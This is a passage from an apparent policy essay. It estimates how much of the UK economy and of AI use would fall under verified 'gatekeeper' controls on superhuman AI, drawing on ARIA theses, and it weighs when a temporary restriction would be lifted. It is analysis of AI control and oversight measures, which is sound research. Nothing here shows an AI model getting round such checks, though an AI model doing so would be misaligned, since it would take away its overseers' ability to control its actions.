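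Under the first thesis's restriction, all use of superhuman AI would be gated, by definition. The gated share of the economy is harder to estimate, because the restriction would also keep superhuman AI out of any work that nobody could model. Services produced 81.2 per cent of value added in 2024, which leaves 18.8 per cent for farming, construction, manufacturing, energy and water. Adding transport, telecommunications and software development (assumed to be another 4 per cent) gives about 28 per cent. If gatekeepers are feasible for half of that and a quarter of health, superhuman AI could work in about 16 per cent of the economy.

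| Case | Share of AI use gated | Share of the economy gated if AI does 10% of the work | If AI does 60% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary use in a few industries | 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Standard practice in infrastructure | 7% | 0.7% | 4% |
| Restriction on superhuman AI | 100% of superhuman AI | 1.6% | 10% |

The bottom row assumes that the AI in the 16 per cent is superhuman and that weaker AI, which the agreement would not cover, does the same share of the work elsewhere. Complete control over the most powerful AI could therefore mean control over only a tenth of the economy.

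Dalrymple's guess for his strictest scheme is similar, at 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. The 16 per cent here is higher, as expected, because an ordinary gatekeeper can accept any safe solution, while the strictest scheme needs a unique one.

These figures are rough, and their weakest assumption is the fraction of work that a gatekeeper can check, which nobody has measured. If that fraction were a tenth in the other infrastructure industries and zero in health, standard practice would cover only about 1 per cent of AI use.

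### What people use AI for now

The share of activity that gatekeepers govern today is probably close to zero, since none of ARIA's first projects is known to have put one into daily use. AI use is also very uneven. People mostly use general models to write, find information and produce code, and much of this is private use that GDP doesn't count.

AI already works on its own for long periods in software. The second thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, which would have taken human engineers two to 17 weeks. Nothing similar has happened in control rooms, where operators still don't trust AI enough. If infrastructure companies use AI a third as much as the average company of their size, making gatekeepers standard practice in infrastructure would cover about 2 per cent of AI use instead of 7 per cent.

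In the first thesis, Dalrymple expected gatekeepers to be useful in commercial work where reliability is key, "unlike entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". These four fields overlap with several official categories, so their size is uncertain. Distribution, hotels and restaurants make up about 12 per cent of the economy once transport is removed from the group. If a third of that is selling, and the other three fields add 4 per cent, the four fields make up 8 per cent of the economy. Since AI is already good at writing advertisements and sales emails, they might account for about 16 per cent of AI use, twice their share of the economy.

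Voluntary gatekeepers would therefore miss a substantial amount of AI use that Dalrymple never expected them to cover. They would miss even more in fields he didn't exclude, such as professional, scientific and support services, which make up 13.6 per cent of the economy, and government and education, which make up about 11 per cent. Lawyers and teachers need reliable AI, but nobody can yet write a specification for good legal advice or a good lesson.

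The restriction would also end the exemption for the set-aside fields. An advertising agency could keep using today's chatbots, but it couldn't use a superhuman one to design a campaign unless somebody proved that the campaign was safe. Nobody knows how to prove that, so the rule would effectively ban this use.

### When a rule about AI becomes a rule about the economy

If AI goes from doing 10 per cent of the work to doing 60 per cent, the gated share of the economy rises sixfold in each case, even if no regulator widens the rules. For example, a power company that replaces its planners with gated AI brings their work under the gatekeeper's control.

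Better modelling would matter just as much under the restriction. If engineers learned to write world models for every kind of work, and superhuman AI did 60 per cent of that work, gatekeepers would govern 60 per cent of the economy. The people who set safety specifications would then be making economic policy, because a limit on the acceptable risk from a factory controller might determine how fast factories run and which ones stay open.

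Other industries also depend on the gated ones. DESNZ figures show who used Britain's electricity in 2025:

| User | Share of final electricity use |
|---|---|
| Homes | 35% |
| Services, including farming | 32% |
| Industry | 28% |
| Transport | 5% |

Almost every business needs some of this electricity, so a gatekeeper that prevented a national blackout would protect nearly the whole economy without governing it. A grid gatekeeper could instruct a data centre to use less power, for example, but would have no control over what the AI inside was doing. Counting every business that needs electricity as gated would put the total near 100 per cent and make the measure useless.

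Dependence on the grid is also likely to grow. Electricity supplied only 19 per cent of the energy that final users consumed in 2025, and transport got 92 per cent of its energy from oil. As drivers switch to electric cars, more journeys will depend on the grid that a gatekeeper protects, though the gatekeeper won't control the cars themselves.

### What could keep the share small

Health is the largest infrastructure industry in the estimates and one of the hardest to model. Without health, standard practice would cover less than 5 per cent of AI use. Hospitals might still put gatekeepers on insulin pumps or medicine deliveries, but these are a small part of what a health service does.

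The economy is also moving towards work that is harder to check. Services rose from 79.8 per cent of value added in 2023 to 81.2 per cent in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, ONS (2026) recorded growth of 5.4 per cent in advertising and market research, while electricity and gas supply shrank by 0.8 per cent and water and waste by 4.5 per cent. Quarterly figures fluctuate, so the longer shift to services is better evidence. Software is a partial exception among services because engineers can verify much of it.

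Success could even make a gated industry look smaller as a share of the economy. If AI cuts an electricity company's wage bill and competition or a regulator forces the company to pass the saving on to customers, the company's value added falls, even though the gatekeeper controls as much electricity as before.

Competition from ungated AI matters most when gatekeepers are voluntary. Suppose two delivery companies start out the same size. One waits for certificates and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other uses ordinary AI and grows by 20 per cent. After ten years the first company has only about 30 per cent of their combined business, even though it has kept all its gatekeepers.

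A single company, with no competitors, balances Britain's national grid, so one decision could put the whole task behind a gatekeeper. Monopoly networks are therefore better places to start than delivery or drug manufacturing, where each company has to decide separately and may lose customers if it adopts a gatekeeper before its competitors do.

### Would a temporary gate come down?

The restriction in the first thesis was a safety measure meant to end within 15 years. If it never ended, it would become a permanent system for controlling the world's most productive technology.

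The best reason to expect the restriction to be removed is that rivals would not have agreed to it otherwise. If the players in Dalrymple's game expected it to last forever, joint restraint would be worth only 0.17 to each, less than the 0.28 from an immediate race. Each would therefore need to believe from the start that the restriction would end, and a government that tried to extend it indefinitely would give the others a reason to leave.

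The drawbacks of waiting would also become more obvious as AI improved. Companies that could not get certificates, such as those selling legal or teaching services, would press for release, as would patients hoping for treatments that gated AI could not develop.

Somebody has to decide when the defences are ready. The thesis requires them to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", but doesn't define this level or name a body to judge it. Some governments would probably be satisfied before others. A government in doubt has reason to extend the restriction by a year, because it can still lift it the year after, whereas releasing superhuman AI may be impossible to undo.

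Dalrymple's numbers can be used to work out how long the players should delay release. Waiting one more year means earning 16.9 per cent of that year's value instead of all of it, which loses about 4.2 per cent of all future value. If releasing now carries a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, and another year of research would cut that risk to 5 per cent, waiting is worth 0.91 of the future value and releasing now is worth 0.90. If the research would cut the risk only to 7 per cent, waiting is worth 0.89, so the players should release now.

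Once the risk is below 4.2 per cent, waiting another year would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. Players with these preferences would therefore lift the restriction while the chance of disaster was still roughly 1 in 25. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, they would wait until the risk fell to about 0.8 per cent. So a patient government might keep the restriction long after an impatient one wanted to lift it, even if both agreed about the danger.

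Interest groups could also prolong the gatekeeper requirement. A company that has spent years building world models and obtaining certificates gains from a rule that keeps out competitors without them. Regulators, auditors and verification firms would depend on it for work. Safety rules for aircraft and medicines have lasted for generations, partly because the public values them and partly because established companies have adapted to them. But those rules were never meant to be temporary, and they don't keep the best technology out of most of the economy.

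The general restriction would probably end or break down, while many individual gatekeepers would stay. A grid operator that adopted a gatekeeper because it couldn't trust ordinary AI would have the same reason to keep it afterwards. The defences would also have to keep running after the release, and their own controllers might still need proofs.

If gatekeepers remained only in infrastructure, the gated share of AI use would drop from 100 per cent of superhuman AI to the 7 per cent in the table. If AI did 60 per cent of the work, the gated share of the economy would fall much less, from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, because the restriction had kept superhuman AI out of most industries.

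### How the second thesis changes the estimates

Ammann's plan lowers the share of activity that gatekeepers would govern in every case, but it could spread proofs to more of the economy. The tools ARIA described in November 2025 would also cover software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents and more informal knowledge. Of the 39 examples in the second thesis, 15 concern software or computer hardware, and another 14 concern controlling machines or running operations such as transport and supply chains.

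If use is voluntary, the usual result would be a verified product made by an ungated AI. If a tenth of all AI work were writing software and 5 per cent of that software came with a proof, 0.5 per cent of AI work would produce something proven. Whether this work counts as gated depends partly on the definition, because Ammann's shared database would act as a gatekeeper for each new theorem but not for the agents' other actions, such as searching the web or sending messages.

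The products could reach industries where the first thesis was of little use. A law firm can't put a gatekeeper on its AI's legal advice, but it can install a verified program for logging in to its computers. If every server in the country ran that program, nearly every industry would rely on a proof, even though the program wouldn't run their businesses.

For critical infrastructure, standard practice might mean that regulators require suppliers to provide verified firewalls and control software. That seems easier than building a gatekeeper for every operation, because one product can serve many companies and engineers don't have to model each company's network. These products could protect all the industries that make up 17 per cent of the economy from some kinds of attack. But the share of those industries' AI use that gatekeepers govern would stay near zero until someone built systems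 that check what the AI does to pumps, trains and power lines.

The case with the restriction changes most. Without a worldwide agreement, nothing in ARIA's plan puts all superhuman AI behind gatekeepers, so the share of activity they govern falls back to whatever operators choose or national regulators require. The question of when to lift the restriction also no longer arises. A utility can keep its verified firewall for as long as it likes, provided engineers renew the proof whenever they change the code.
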